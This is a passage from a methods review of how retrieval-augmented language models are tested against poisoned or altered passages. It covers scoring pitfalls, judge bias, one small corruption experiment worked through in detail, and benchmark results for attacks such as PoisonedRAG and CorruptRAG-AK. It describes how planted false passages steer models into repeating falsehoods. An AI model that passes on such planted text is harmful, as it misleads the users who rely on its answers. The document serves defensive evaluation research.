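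Part of this contrast comes from the scoring. GPT-OSS-120B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it hit the experiment's 256-token limit on 14% to 23% of the questions. The scoring program counted those unfinished replies as drift. They could account for most of the model's extra drift, and some might have been abstentions if the model had finished. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-72B are easier to compare because neither had this problem. Their adoption rates are within a point of each other, but GPT-4o-mini lost more correct answers, mainly because it abstained more often.

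The drift label also covers some correct answers in a form that the program failed to extract. One of the two researchers reread 250 clean-condition answers labelled as drift and found that 15% contained the right answer. Lee and Kim score by strict exact match, which helps explain why the models got only 28% to 47% of questions right with clean passages. Accepting any answer that contained the answer key raised accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points, but moved the rates on clean-correct questions by at most two points. Comparing each question with its own clean result evidently removes much of the error from strict matching.

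### Whether repeating a false passage is an error

All the rates so far that compare answers with the truth count an answer that adopts the planted falsehood as a failure, but a second family of tests counts it as a success.

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 4,900 problems. About 1,000 of them pair a school science question with a passage that contradicts common knowledge. One question is why a tree branch floats on water. The passage, written by a language model, describes wood as magnetic, and the benchmark marks "Wood is magnetic" as right and "Wood is buoyant" as wrong. The prompt tells the model being tested to answer "using only the information provided in the context".

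GPT-4o, a 2024 model, answered 96.3% of these questions correctly without a passage. When given the false passage, it gave the answer the passage supported only 47.5% of the time. Ming and colleagues regard this low score as a failure to stay faithful to the passage, since people could find the expected answer there 95% of the time. In a robustness test, the same 47.5% would be the rate at which the model adopted false answers, so a lower number would be better.

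Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, gave newer models 100 of these problems without the multiple-choice options. GPT-5-chat followed the false passage 92% of the time and GPT-5-mini 72%. The format differs too much for a close comparison with GPT-4o. Whether 92% is a good result depends on which kind of test this is.

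Even "attack success rate" changes meaning between the two families. Sharma and colleagues reword the question and leave the passage alone. They then compute:

*attack success = answers that turn from faithful to unfaithful / answers that were faithful before*

A model that switched from "Wood is magnetic" to "Wood is buoyant" would raise this rate on FaithEval but lower it under Zou and colleagues' formula. Sharma and colleagues also count abstentions as unfaithful, as in the last row of the table of six rates.

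One argument for scoring faithfulness is that a model favouring its memory over retrieved passages will reject correct updates as well as planted falsehoods, which defeats the purpose of retrieval. A model that departs from its passage may also give a false answer. *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025) describes a test in which Mistral-7B read that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, and was then asked who lives in Russia. It replied that neither did, because "The name Li Wei is of Chinese origin". The model had no knowledge of Li Wei and relied on a stereotype about the name.

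Faithful errors are also easier to repair. If a model repeats a wrong date from a company document, someone can find the date in the document and correct it. But if the model replaces a correct date with one from memory without saying so, checking the cited document won't show where the error came from. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) treats this silent overriding as the failure that should be measured.

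On the other hand, someone may have planted a false passage to deceive the user. A developer who trained a model to score well on FaithEval's false passages would be training it to repeat planted text. In the 2025 paper with the Li Wei example, Llama-3-70B also answers a counterfactual question with "I apologize, but the fact provided is incorrect." That reply fails a test of whether the model adheres to the passage, but most people asking a factual question would be glad to get it.

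Bang and colleagues say that whether following instructions or being factually right matters more should depend on the application. Faithfulness fits questions about what a text contains, such as the notice period in a contract, a firm's travel policy, the plot of a novel, or a summary of a witness statement. Correctness fits a public search engine or a health assistant that draws on the open web, where the user did not choose the documents and cannot vouch for them. A hospital assistant needs both, because it should follow the local protocol when it differs from common practice, but should give a warning if a dose is ten times too high.

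Much of the dispute goes away once a test's scoring matches its prompt. If the prompt tells the model to use only the passages, a model that repeats a false passage has followed instructions. The fooled rate then measures how exposed the whole system is to bad documents, and is only weak evidence that the model reads badly or is gullible. If the prompt allows outside knowledge, repeating an obvious falsehood is also a fault in the model.

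Defining the ideal reply is harder. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) defines a faithful model as one that answers when the passages contain enough information and abstains when they don't. Under this definition, a model that declines to repeat a fluent but false passage makes an error, because the passage contains an answer. Yet a careful assistant might say, "The passage gives 1976, but the last landing was in 1972." This reply gives both the passage's answer and the true one, and it doesn't fit neatly into any of the four outcomes. Researchers who expect such replies should give them a separate category.

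### When the words match but the meaning does not

String matching also fails on replies that mention two answers. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Spain, the planted answer is Paris, and the model replies "Madrid, not Paris." *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) counts an answer as accurate if it contains the true string and as a successful attack if it contains the planted one, so it would count this reply as both.

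A common fix is to require that the reply contain the planted string and not the true one. This handles the Madrid example, but *PURPOSE* (2026) gives two cases where it fails. In one, the model treated both 1850 and 1851 as correct. Its reply included the true year, so the rule counted the attack as a failure. In the other, the true answer was "midpiece" and the planted answer was a longer phrase containing that word. Any reply that gave the planted answer also contained the true one, so the rule could never count the attack as a success.

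Very short answers cause a different error. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that if the planted answer is "no", a program will find it inside "I do not know" and count an abstention as a successful attack. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) uses a stricter rule that would avoid this error: the planted value must appear, the true value must be absent, and the system must not have declined to answer. This rule would still miss the 1850 case. The paper's results are averages over three trials of each question.

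These faults matter little when models give short, direct answers. Zou and colleagues checked their substring results on Natural Questions by hand. For GPT-4, the success rate was 97% by substring matching and 92% by the manual check. For PaLM 2, the rates were 97% and 98%.

The choice between string matching and a model judge matters much more when the system discusses its evidence, as many defended systems do. Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of TrustRAG, a defence that filters out suspicious passages and has the model reconcile the rest with its own knowledge. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage each, 60 answers contained the planted string without the defence and 60 with it, so the defence appeared useless by that measure. When a model judged whether each answer endorsed the planted claim, the count was 35 without the defence and 11 with it.

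The tie at 60 arose because the defence removed the planted string from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of answers and found that the model had stopped endorsing the falsehood in 16 of the 20 removals. In 14 of the 20 introductions, the defended model mentioned the planted answer only to question or reject it.

The scoring method can reverse the ranking of two defences. On Natural Questions, 46 of TrustRAG's answers contained the planted string, against 42 for KeywordAgg, a defence that answers from each passage separately and then combines the keywords. The judge counted 7 endorsements of the planted answer for TrustRAG and 20 for KeywordAgg. If the judge was right, string matching made the worse defence look better.

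### When the judge already knows the answer

Model judges are reliable on ordinary factual questions. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) compared a judge's labels with a person's and found agreement of 98% to 100%, depending on the type of question.

Answers are harder to judge in corruption tests. People checked 95 of the judge's endorsement verdicts in Dahal and Xiong's study and agreed with 64. The judge had returned "uncertain" for 26 of the other 31, and its yes-or-no verdicts matched people's in 64 of 69 cases. A low endorsement count may therefore miss some answers that adopted a falsehood. The judge also reached no verdict on whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to clean HotpotQA questions were correct, so the 11 endorsements don't show that the defended system remained useful.

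A judge can also grade by its own knowledge instead of the answer key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced true answer keys with false ones and asked thirteen models to grade against them. The judges' most serious error was to reject answers that agreed with the false key, even though those answers should have passed. On open Natural Questions, when the false key was a random name or date of the same type as the true answer, Llama-3.3-70B's grading accuracy fell from 97.6% to 64.2%, while GPT-5's fell only from 98.4% to 95.7%.

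If an experimenter gives a judge the planted falsehood as the key and asks whether the answer is "correct", the judge may mark a matching answer wrong because the falsehood is false. The measured adoption rate will then be too low. In a faithfulness test like FaithEval, the same error makes models look less faithful than they are. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) describes this error in a study of text generated from true and false data. With Kimi K3, a judge that agreed well with people, false data lowered faithfulness scores by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, an effect that a poorer judge would have exaggerated.

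Better instructions help only partly. Lee, Hwang and colleagues told GPT-4o more firmly to follow the key, which cut its accuracy loss on the random swaps from 37 to 23 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step raised the loss to 40 points.

It isn't clear whether stronger judges will fix this. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that they may make it worse, because GPT-5.2 knew more of the answers in the paper's dataset and its performance suffered most when passages conflicted with its knowledge. But that is an inference from how the model answers questions. The small drop for GPT-5 is better evidence because it comes from a direct test of grading, though it is a result for only one strong judge.

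The safest approach is to ask the judge separately whether the answer matches the true key and whether it asserts the planted statement, regardless of that statement's truth. The judge then never has to accept a falsehood. If the model is asked for a short final answer, a program can settle most cases and leave the judge only the replies that match both strings or neither. People should then read a sample from each group, including replies cut short by a token limit. If the researchers publish the four counts and list uncertain verdicts separately, readers can calculate whichever hallucination rate they need.

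## Running the test with controls: one experiment worked through

Fasolino's experiment on altered passages is small enough to follow from start to finish. He ran it twice because the first version mistakenly included a false passage in the clean baseline. The passages come mostly from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset that pairs claims with evidence sentences from Wikipedia, and the questions are about famous subjects such as the Eiffel Tower and Barack Obama. The percentages come from one small system tested on easy facts, but the same design would also work with the larger datasets SQuAD and Natural Questions.

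The index holds 19,597 FEVER sentences and ten longer passages that Fasolino wrote because single sentences were often too terse to support an answer. For each question, the search step returns three passages, and Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model from 2024, answers from them. Fasolino used a version compressed to 4 bits per parameter, which runs on a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

Between search and prompt, a program tries to edit one, two or three of the passages by one of three rules:

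- an entity swap moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Madrid;
- a number swap turns "over 13,000 miles" into "over 3,000 miles";
- a negation makes Obama "never the 44th President".

The question list has 49 entries but only 37 distinct questions. Testing each entry with every combination of three rules, three doses and three random draws of the edits takes 1,323 runs. Four control conditions add 147 runs each (49 entries, three times each), for a total of 1,911 generated answers, which took about 38 hours.

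### A clean baseline with a false passage in it

In the first version, the experimenter requested a share *p* of the *k* = 3 passages, and the program worked out the number to corrupt as

*m = max(1, ⌊kp⌋)*

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Taking the maximum with 1 stops a small share from rounding down to no corruption at all, but it also overrides a request for zero.

| Requested share | ⌊3p⌋ | Passages corrupted |
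|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

The published "no attack" row was therefore an attack, and the first two levels were the same test.

The fault was visible in the answers. One reply in the supposedly clean row read "The context states the Eiffel Tower is located in Madrid, Germany", which the model could only have got from edited text. The counts were also suspicious. Each run paired an answer from clean passages with an answer from the "zero" condition. In 14 pairs only the clean-passage answer was correct, and in one pair only the "zero" answer was. If the prompts had been identical, these two outcomes would have been equally likely, and a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 1 would occur about once in a thousand experiments. A reviewer told Fasolino that random variation couldn't explain the split.

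At dose zero, the repaired program checks that the two prompts are byte-for-byte identical before generating answers. It also randomizes which answer comes first. In 147 such dose-zero pairs, the two answers matched word for word 88.4% of the time, and only one pair differed in correctness. This control measures how much answers vary when nothing has changed, so the experimenter can separate that variation from the effect of corruption.

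Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, doesn't always remove all the variation. Fasolino's was already 0.1, and *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 9% of Llama 3.1 8B's repeated runs even at 0. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this changes the behaviour under test and can make scores vary more from question to question.

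### The dose that reached the prompt

The program's rules cannot make every requested edit, because many FEVER sentences contain no number and others name no entity on the program's substitution list. The repaired program logged every edit, and the table gives the share of runs in which it made all the requested edits.

| Rule | 1 requested | 2 requested | 3 requested | Average edits when 3 requested |
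|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity swap | 52% | 40% | 29% | 1.59 |
| Number swap | 41% | 18% | 6% | 1.31 |
| Negation | 57% | 44% | 37% | 1.92 |

Only about 36% of runs across the grid received the requested dose. Plotting errors against requested dose would understate the effect of three false passages, because the "three passages" group would include many lightly corrupted prompts.

The shortfall also undermines comparisons between the rules. In his first version, Fasolino ranked entity swaps as the most damaging and negation as the least. The scoring also biased that comparison, because it looked for a keyword from the answer key, which negation leaves in the passage and an entity swap removes. In the second version, the fooled rates were 40.1% for entity swaps, 37.4% for number swaps and 26.6% for negation, but the 95% interval for every pairwise difference included zero. Among runs with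 all three edits in place, no question appeared under both entity and number swaps, and only five appeared under both entity swaps and negation. He withdrew the ranking and didn't replace it.

### Failures rise, but repetition of the falsehood does not keep rising

The main results group the 1,323 runs by applied dose.

| Passages edited | Fooled rate (95% interval) | Abstention | Adoption | Runs |
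|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% (0.0–1.3) | 31.3% | 0.0% | 418 |
| 1 | 35.7% (25.0–47.6) | 34.8% | 10.8% | 511 |
| 2 | 54.0% (40.1–66.5) | 46.0% | 23.5% | 289 |
| 3 | 72.0% (51.5–92.0) | 62.9% | 15.2% | 105 |

The percentages can't be added up, because the fooled rate covers only clean-correct questions, while adoption and abstention cover every run in a table row. Adoption in the first row has to be 0%, since adoption means repeating a logged edit and these runs had none, so the informative figure in that row is the 0.4% fooled rate.

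Between two and three edits, abstention rises by 17 percentage points and adoption falls by 8. Fasolino attributes this to a model becoming less likely to assert anything, including the falsehood, when all its passages are corrupted. The fooled rate can keep rising while adoption falls because it also counts abstentions on clean-correct questions as failures.

The fall in adoption is less certain than it looks, because the mix of rules changes from row to row. The model repeated a planted name or number in 15.2% of runs but a planted negation in only 1.1%. The second figure is a lower bound because the scoring program could recognize only explicit negations. Fasolino's percentages imply that negation accounts for 54 of the 105 runs with three edits, compared with roughly a third of the runs with two. Without negation, adoption is between 32% and 38% at two edits and 29% at three, which is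 a small change for so few questions.

The two remaining rules also moved in opposite directions, with adoption of swapped entities falling from 38% to 14% and adoption of swapped numbers rising from 32% to 100%. But the 100% comes from nine runs, most likely three entries with three draws each. The model may have adopted fewer swapped entities because the edits sometimes contradicted each other, as in "Madrid, Germany". A test with consistent false passages might find no such fall.

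An abstention also doesn't prove that the model rejected the falsehood. Of the answers that contained a planted value, 57.6% also declined to commit. Such a reply still shows the reader the false location before adding that the context is insufficient. The scoring can't show whether these replies endorsed the planted value. It detected abstention from a list of phrases that includes "unclear" and "not provided", and adoption from the presence of the planted value, and nobody checked a sample of the labels by hand. Some of the replies may have mentioned the planted value only to question it, as many of the defended answers in Dahal and Xiong's study did.

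Fasolino's first version also reported that unsupported answers became rarer as corruption grew, falling from 28.9% to 12.2%. It counted an answer as unsupported if fewer than 30% of the answer's words appeared in the passages. Those passages were the corrupted ones, so an answer that copied a falsehood counted as supported. Every abstention also counted as supported, and abstentions became more common as corruption grew. Among committed answers alone, the rate fell unevenly from 33.1% to 25.4%. The original figures suggested that hallucination declined under attack, even though correct answers were becoming rarer. He withdrew this claim, along with a headline drop in accuracy from 77.9% to 43.5%, which had mixed the effect of the attack with a difference between two sets of runs.

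### What the passages were worth

Two controls use no corrupted passages. The closed-book condition removes the passages, and the irrelevant condition replaces them with three true passages on other subjects but keeps the usual instruction to answer only from the context.

| Condition | Correct | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Clean passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Closed-book | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Irrelevant passages | 0.0% | 100.0% |

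The model scored six percentage points higher without retrieval than with it. It answered eight questions correctly closed-book but missed them when given clean passages, because the search hadn't found the relevant text. Asked which team Kaepernick played for, it answered "San Francisco 49ers" from memory and "Not enough information" when it had passages. The gap is only nine runs in 147, and the closed-book prompt necessarily had a different instruction, so the comparison doesn't establish that retrieval hurts in general. The closed-book score does show that the model already knew most of these answers. It wouldn't know the answers to questions about a company's private records, so this experiment can't predict how it would respond to false passages there.

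In the irrelevant condition, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. This shows how strongly the instruction controls the result, and much of the abstention under corruption may also come from following the prompt. Fasolino concludes that passages replace the model's memory under this instruction, so memory does not counteract corrupted evidence. His data support this for irrelevant passages. With three edited passages, however, 28% of clean-correct runs still produced the right answer, which could have come from memory or from a true statement that remained in the passages.

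Testing the instruction directly requires running the same questions with and without it, which Fasolino didn't do. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 959 multiple-choice questions and six models, including an uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B. One prompt gave no guidance on how to use the passage. The other told the models to use only evidence that applied to the question, not to correct that evidence from outside knowledge, and to abstain if the evidence was missing or conflicting. The table shows averages across the six models. The rows for misleading passages include only the questions that each model had answered correctly closed-book.

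| Passage supplied | Outcome | No guidance | Context-only instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, but about another year, place or person | Abstention | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| The same | Correct | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| False | Planted answer chosen | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| True and relevant | Correct | 98.7% | 91.3% |

The instruction turned most answers from memory into abstentions when the passage didn't apply, but barely reduced adoption when a false passage seemed to answer the question. A looser prompt would probably have lowered Fasolino's abstention rates and produced more correct answers from memory. There is less reason to expect it would have reduced adoption.

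The high abstention also appears on datasets other than FEVER. Setiawan tested the same 4-bit Llama model and two other small models on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, instructing them to abstain if the context was insufficient. The models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when one passage supported a planted answer.

### How much 37 questions can tell us

Fasolino calculated his intervals by resampling questions. He drew 37 questions at random from the original 37, allowing repeats, and recalculated the fooled rate using all the runs for each question drawn. He did this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

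Resampling the individual runs would have been wrong because runs on the same question resemble each other. If the model readily says the Eiffel Tower is in Madrid, nine runs on that question will produce nearly the same failure nine times. Miller makes this point about repeated answers in general. He also notes that SQuAD's questions come in related groups because several share a paragraph. On DROP, a similar reading test, accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error.

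If the 105 runs at Fasolino's top dose had been independent, the interval around the 72% fooled rate would have been about 63% to 81%. His interval is 51.5% to 92.0%, about as wide as 19 independent runs would give.

Survey researchers have a formula for this loss of precision. If each question has *m* runs and *ρ* measures how alike they are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), the standard error grows by a factor of

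*√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked this kind of prediction on school mathematics problems built from templates. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants of each of ten templates. For a corruption test, another hundred distinct questions would therefore help far more than another hundred draws on the old ones. Halving Fasolino's intervals would take about four times as many questions.

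Even resampling by question tends to give intervals that are too narrow when there are few questions. In Qiu's ten-template test, intervals from resampled templates contained the true score 85% of the time instead of 95%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found similar shortfalls in simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They also note that the standard interval has zero width when a model gets everything right or everything wrong, as happens here with the 100% adoption of number swaps. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, would run from 44% to 100% for three questions out of three.

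Fasolino's central finding holds despite these doubts, because the gap between 0.4% and 35.7% is far larger than any plausible error. The shape of the curve above one passage is much less certain, because the intervals for neighbouring doses overlap.

### Why the applied dose is not a fair comparison

Sorting runs by applied dose creates a new problem, because different doses can then have different kinds of questions. The program chose the requested dose for every question, but the applied dose depended on what the passages contained. The model abstained in 31.3% of runs with no edits and 12.2% of runs in the clean condition, although it saw only clean passages in both. Almost none of those abstentions raised the fooled rate, so they must come from questions that the system already failed with clean passages. The runs with no edits evidently include more of the questions for which the search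 returned poor evidence.

Medical researchers face the same difficulty when patients don't take the treatment assigned to them. In *Why intention-to-treat matters*, Ferreira and Tanni (2026) describe a trial of two breathing treatments in which 6.6% of patients switched, often because they were getting worse. Grouping patients by the treatment they received would mix the treatment's effect with differences in how ill they were, so researchers normally compare the groups as assigned. The equivalent of that 6.6% in Fasolino's experiment is about 64%.

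His fooled rates are still sound as before-and-after comparisons, because each one compares questions with their own clean results. The comparison between doses is weaker, because questions with three editable passages may be easier or harder to corrupt than questions with one. Some of the rise from 35.7% to 72.0% could therefore reflect the questions instead of the dose. Reporting results by requested dose as well would give a fair comparison, though of a weaker treatment.

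A better remedy is to have a program check before the experiment which questions have three editable passages, then run each of those questions at every dose. Medical trials can only approximate this. Dodd, White and Williamson (2017), in *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials*, discuss a trial of vitamin A in Indonesian villages, where a fifth of the children assigned to the vitamin never received it. Infant deaths differed by about 40% between the groups as assigned. Among children who would have taken the vitamin if assigned it, the estimated reduction was more than 70%, but the researchers had to infer which children those were.

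Another limitation is that the program replaces whatever name or number it finds, which need not be the one the question asks about, so a passage can count as corrupted while the sentence with the answer stays true. This probably helps explain why adoption was so low. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, every false passage stated the planted answer directly. Llama 3.1 8B chose that answer 65.6% of the time under their context-only instruction, compared with 15.2% for Fasolino's fully edited prompts. The multiple-choice format may account for some of the difference.

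### A checklist for planning or judging a test

1. Include a true zero dose. Have the program confirm that the two prompts are identical, then count how often the answers differ anyway.
2. Log every edit in the finished prompt, and record whether it changed the statement that answers the question. Report both requested and applied dose.
3. Use questions whose passages all accept the edit, and run each question at every dose.
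4. Add closed-book and irrelevant-passage conditions, and print the exact instruction for each.
5. Count true answers, planted falsehoods, other errors and abstentions separately, and say how many replies fit two groups. Have a person read a sample.
6. Spend the budget on distinct questions before repeated runs. Resample by question, or by paragraph for SQuAD; *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does this kind of resampling.
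7. In a published test, compare abstention at zero dose with abstention in the clean condition. If they differ by more than chance, the doses contain different questions or the baseline isn't clean.

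## Error rates as more of the evidence is false

The fooled rate in Fasolino's experiment rose with each additional edited passage, but he used only 37 questions, all easy. Other researchers have run similar tests with more questions or stronger models, and their results follow different patterns. In some tests, the first false text added causes most of the increase in errors, while in others the error rate barely rises until false passages outnumber true ones. Much of the difference depends on whether anything else in the prompt states the true answer.

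### Adding true passages on SQuAD and Natural Questions

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) presents RAG Security Bench, a large benchmark that covers both SQuAD and Natural Questions at several levels of corruption, although it varies the number of true passages instead of false ones. It runs 13 attacks on five datasets, with 100 targeted questions per dataset. The search step returns five passages. GPT-4o-mini answers from them and also judges whether each answer matches the correct answer or the planted falsehood.

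The researchers repeated every attack on two enlarged copies of each dataset. For each targeted question, GPT-4o-mini wrote extra passages supporting the true answer, five for the medium copy and thirty for the large one. The researchers tailored these passages to the question so that the search step would rank them highly.

The table shows the results for the PoisonedRAG attack. The third column converts the benchmark's retrieval score into a number of passages, assuming five planted passages per question, as in the original attack. The last column is what remains after subtracting the two columns before it.

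| Dataset | True passages added | Planted passages among the five retrieved | Attack success | Correct | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0 | 4.8 | 62% | 27% | 11% |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 2.4 | 11% | 65% | 24% |
| Natural Questions | 30 | 1.0 | 3% | 89% | 8% |
| SQuAD | 0 | 4.8 | 91% | 8% | 1% |
| SQuAD | 5 | 2.2 | 21% | 52% | 27% |
| SQuAD | 30 | 0.6 | 4% | 89% | 7% |

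In each half of the table, attack success rises from the bottom row to the top as planted passages fill more of the prompt. On SQuAD, it is 4% when they fill about an eighth of the prompt, 21% when they fill a little under half, and 91% when they fill nearly all of it. Natural Questions follows the same pattern, with most of the rise in the second half of the range. The added passages both push planted ones out of the top five and contradict those that remain. These two effects always occur together here, so the benchmark can't show how much each contributes.

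When the evidence is split roughly evenly, about a quarter of the answers match neither the truth nor the planted falsehood. These could be abstentions, drift or replies the judge couldn't classify, and the benchmark doesn't separate them. On SQuAD, adding the first five true passages cut attack success by 70 percentage points but raised correct answers by only 44 points.

These results come from conditions that favour the true answer, because few real collections hold thirty passages written to answer one particular question. In the unmodified Natural Questions collection, the search step usually found only one passage supporting the true answer, even with no attack.

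The outcome depends on the kind of false passage as well as the share. Another attack in the benchmark, CorruptRAG-AK, got about two of its passages into the top five on the medium copy of Natural Questions, slightly fewer than PoisonedRAG, but it succeeded on 50% of questions, compared with 11% for PoisonedRAG. A statement such as "models resist until half the passages are false" can therefore hold only for a particular kind of false passage.

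### Why ordinary search results don't dilute a false passage

In *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2024) put one false passage in the prompt for questions from Natural Questions, then added more and more ordinary search results, which barely improved scores. Passages written to state the true answer did offset the false ones, and they helped most when the prompt contained several falsehoods.

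An example from the paper suggests why. The question is how many episodes season 4 of the television series *Chicago Fire* has. The correct answer in the answer key is 23, and the planted answer is 24. The search returned ten passages, four planted and six genuine. The genuine ones covered ratings, renewals and crossover episodes, but none gave the total for season 4, and one even gave 24 as the total for season 1. The false passages were therefore the only evidence about the question, although they made up only 40% of the prompt.

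Zhang and colleagues found the same on the original Natural Questions collection, where most attacks stayed effective however many passages the system retrieved. The extra passages were mostly irrelevant. On the enlarged copies of the collection, retrieving more passages brought in more planted ones but didn't make most attacks more successful, because it also brought in more true ones.

Su and colleagues suggest that the number of false passages matters more than their share of the prompt, but another of their results doesn't fit this well. They score answers with an F1 that combines the share correct among questions the model answered with the share correct among all questions, not one based on word overlap. With one false passage as the only passage in the prompt, GPT-4o scored 59.8 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 59.4. When the researchers planted five false passages in the collection and used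 an ordinary search to pick ten results, the scores rose to 67.7 and 75.9. The search missed all five planted passages on only 6% of questions, too few to explain the gain. The weaker GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B scored lower with the search results than with the single false passage. Genuine passages that don't contain the answer may help a strong model reject a false one, but the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

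### How much damage the first dose does

A single false passage can overturn many answers that a model would otherwise get right. The next table shows the results for Natural Questions when the only passage in the prompt was false. Su and colleagues had models choose between the true answer, the planted answer and "I don't know", so models could not drift to a different wrong answer, and the share of planted answers is what remains after subtracting the other two.

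| Model | Correct, closed-book | Correct, one false passage | Planted answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 58% | 36% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 92% | 33% | 53% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92% | 49% | 16% | 35% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90% | 49% | 43% | 8% |

All four models date from 2024, and the multiple-choice format raises the closed-book scores because a model only has to recognize the right answer. The models still differed widely. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3-70B kept the same share of correct answers, but Llama adopted the falsehood more than twice as often because Claude abstained on a third of the questions.

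A single false passage also does considerable damage when there are true passages alongside it. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) planted one, three or five false passages for each of 150 questions about British building rules, such as the minimum width of an escape stair. LightRAG, the system under test, retrieves both text and entries from an automatically built graph of facts. The figures below are averages over the two halves of the thesis's question set.

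| Planted passages | True value missing from the answer | Planted value given instead | Planted share of cited references |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 13% | 22% |
| 3 | 48% | 16% | 32% |
| 5 | 61% | 24% | 42% |

Without planted passages, the system got about 87% of these questions right, so the true value was missing from at most about 13% of answers. The first planted passage raised that share by at least 24 percentage points, and the next four together raised it by another 24. Better retrieval can't explain the later rise, because every answer already cited the planted passage when there was only one. The extra passages changed the balance of the evidence, but they were never a majority of the references.

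At every dose, more than half of the answers that lost the true value weren't scored as adopting the planted one. The scoring also misses some harm. In three separate cases, the thesis added one fabricated notice of a 2026 amendment, and all 18 answers presented the false value as current. None counted as a successful attack because the answers also mentioned the true value as the superseded rule.

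*Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (Shah, 2026) tested two levels of corruption, and most of the drop in accuracy had already occurred at the lower one. Each of 190 English claims came with a fact-checking article from which GPT-4o-mini had removed the verdict. A program then altered details in 40% or 70% of the affected sentences, starting with those most similar to the claim. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 80% with the intact article to 22% at the lower level and 17% at the higher one. On German claims and evidence, it fell from 71% to 31% and then 24%.

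The curve flattens because the program edits the most relevant sentences first. By 40%, it has probably changed most of the text that bears on the claim, and later edits affect less relevant sentences. A corruption level of 40% can therefore alter almost all of the useful evidence, as in the *Chicago Fire* prompt.

As a control, Shah also deleted the most similar sentences instead of editing them. At the 40% level, deletion cut English accuracy from 80% to 56%, so missing evidence could account for about 24 points of the 58-point loss and the false details for the other 34. The accuracy figures need careful interpretation because almost every claim in the set is false and only "Refuted" counts as correct. A model that answered "Conflicting Evidence" after reading a half-altered article would be marked wrong, even though that might be a sensible verdict.

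### From one false passage to three

In *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval*, Yigit-Sert (2026) kept three passages in the prompt and replaced the true ones with false ones one at a time. The 100 questions came from TruthfulQA, a dataset about common misconceptions. Yigit-Sert used Llama 3.1 8B to write the false passages and prompted the answering model to choose the most reliable information if passages conflicted.

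The main measure is the parametric override rate, the share of questions a model gets wrong with passages after answering them correctly without any:

*override rate = closed-book-correct questions answered wrongly with passages / all closed-book-correct questions*

GPT-4o answered 74 of the 100 questions correctly closed-book, and Llama 3.1 8B answered 49. The counts in parentheses are whole numbers that reproduce the published rates. Llama's rates fit a total of 48 questions, not 49.

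| False passages | GPT-4o override rate | Llama 3.1 8B override rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 0.378 (28 of 74) | 0.417 (20 of 48) |
| 1 of 3 | 0.419 (31) | 0.479 (23) |
| 2 of 3 | 0.459 (34) | 0.583 (28) |
| 3 of 3 | 0.568 (42) | 0.563 (27) |

Even with three supposedly clean passages (the first row), GPT-4o missed 28 questions it had previously answered correctly, two-thirds as many as when every passage was false. The likely cause is poor evidence. A word-matching search picked the passages from Wikipedia, and a program cut each to its first three or four sentences, which may not have contained the answer. Any reply that didn't state the correct fact counted as wrong, so abstentions also raised the override rate.

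This baseline makes the override rate a poor substitute for the fooled rate. With clean passages, GPT-4o still had 46 correct answers. It lost a net 3 of them with one false passage, 6 with two and 14 with three. More than half of its loss came at the last step, when no true passage remained. Llama still had 28 correct answers with clean passages and lost a net 3 with one false passage, 8 with two and 7 with three. Its largest drop came when false passages became the majority.

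Those differences come from very few questions, and Llama's apparent recovery at the full dose is a difference of one answer. Yigit-Sert's significance tests confirm that accuracy changed across the four conditions (*p* = 0.004 for GPT-4o and 0.003 for Llama), but they don't show at which step it changed.

In a typical switch, a model was asked how many neurons the human brain has. It answered 86 billion from memory and "more than 86 billion" with clean passages, but 97 billion when two of its three passages were false.

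### How confident the wrong answers sound

Yigit-Sert also read each answer and scored its wording as 0 if it hedged, 1 if it was neutral and 2 if it was assertive. "Confidence inflation" is then the change in the average score of wrong answers:

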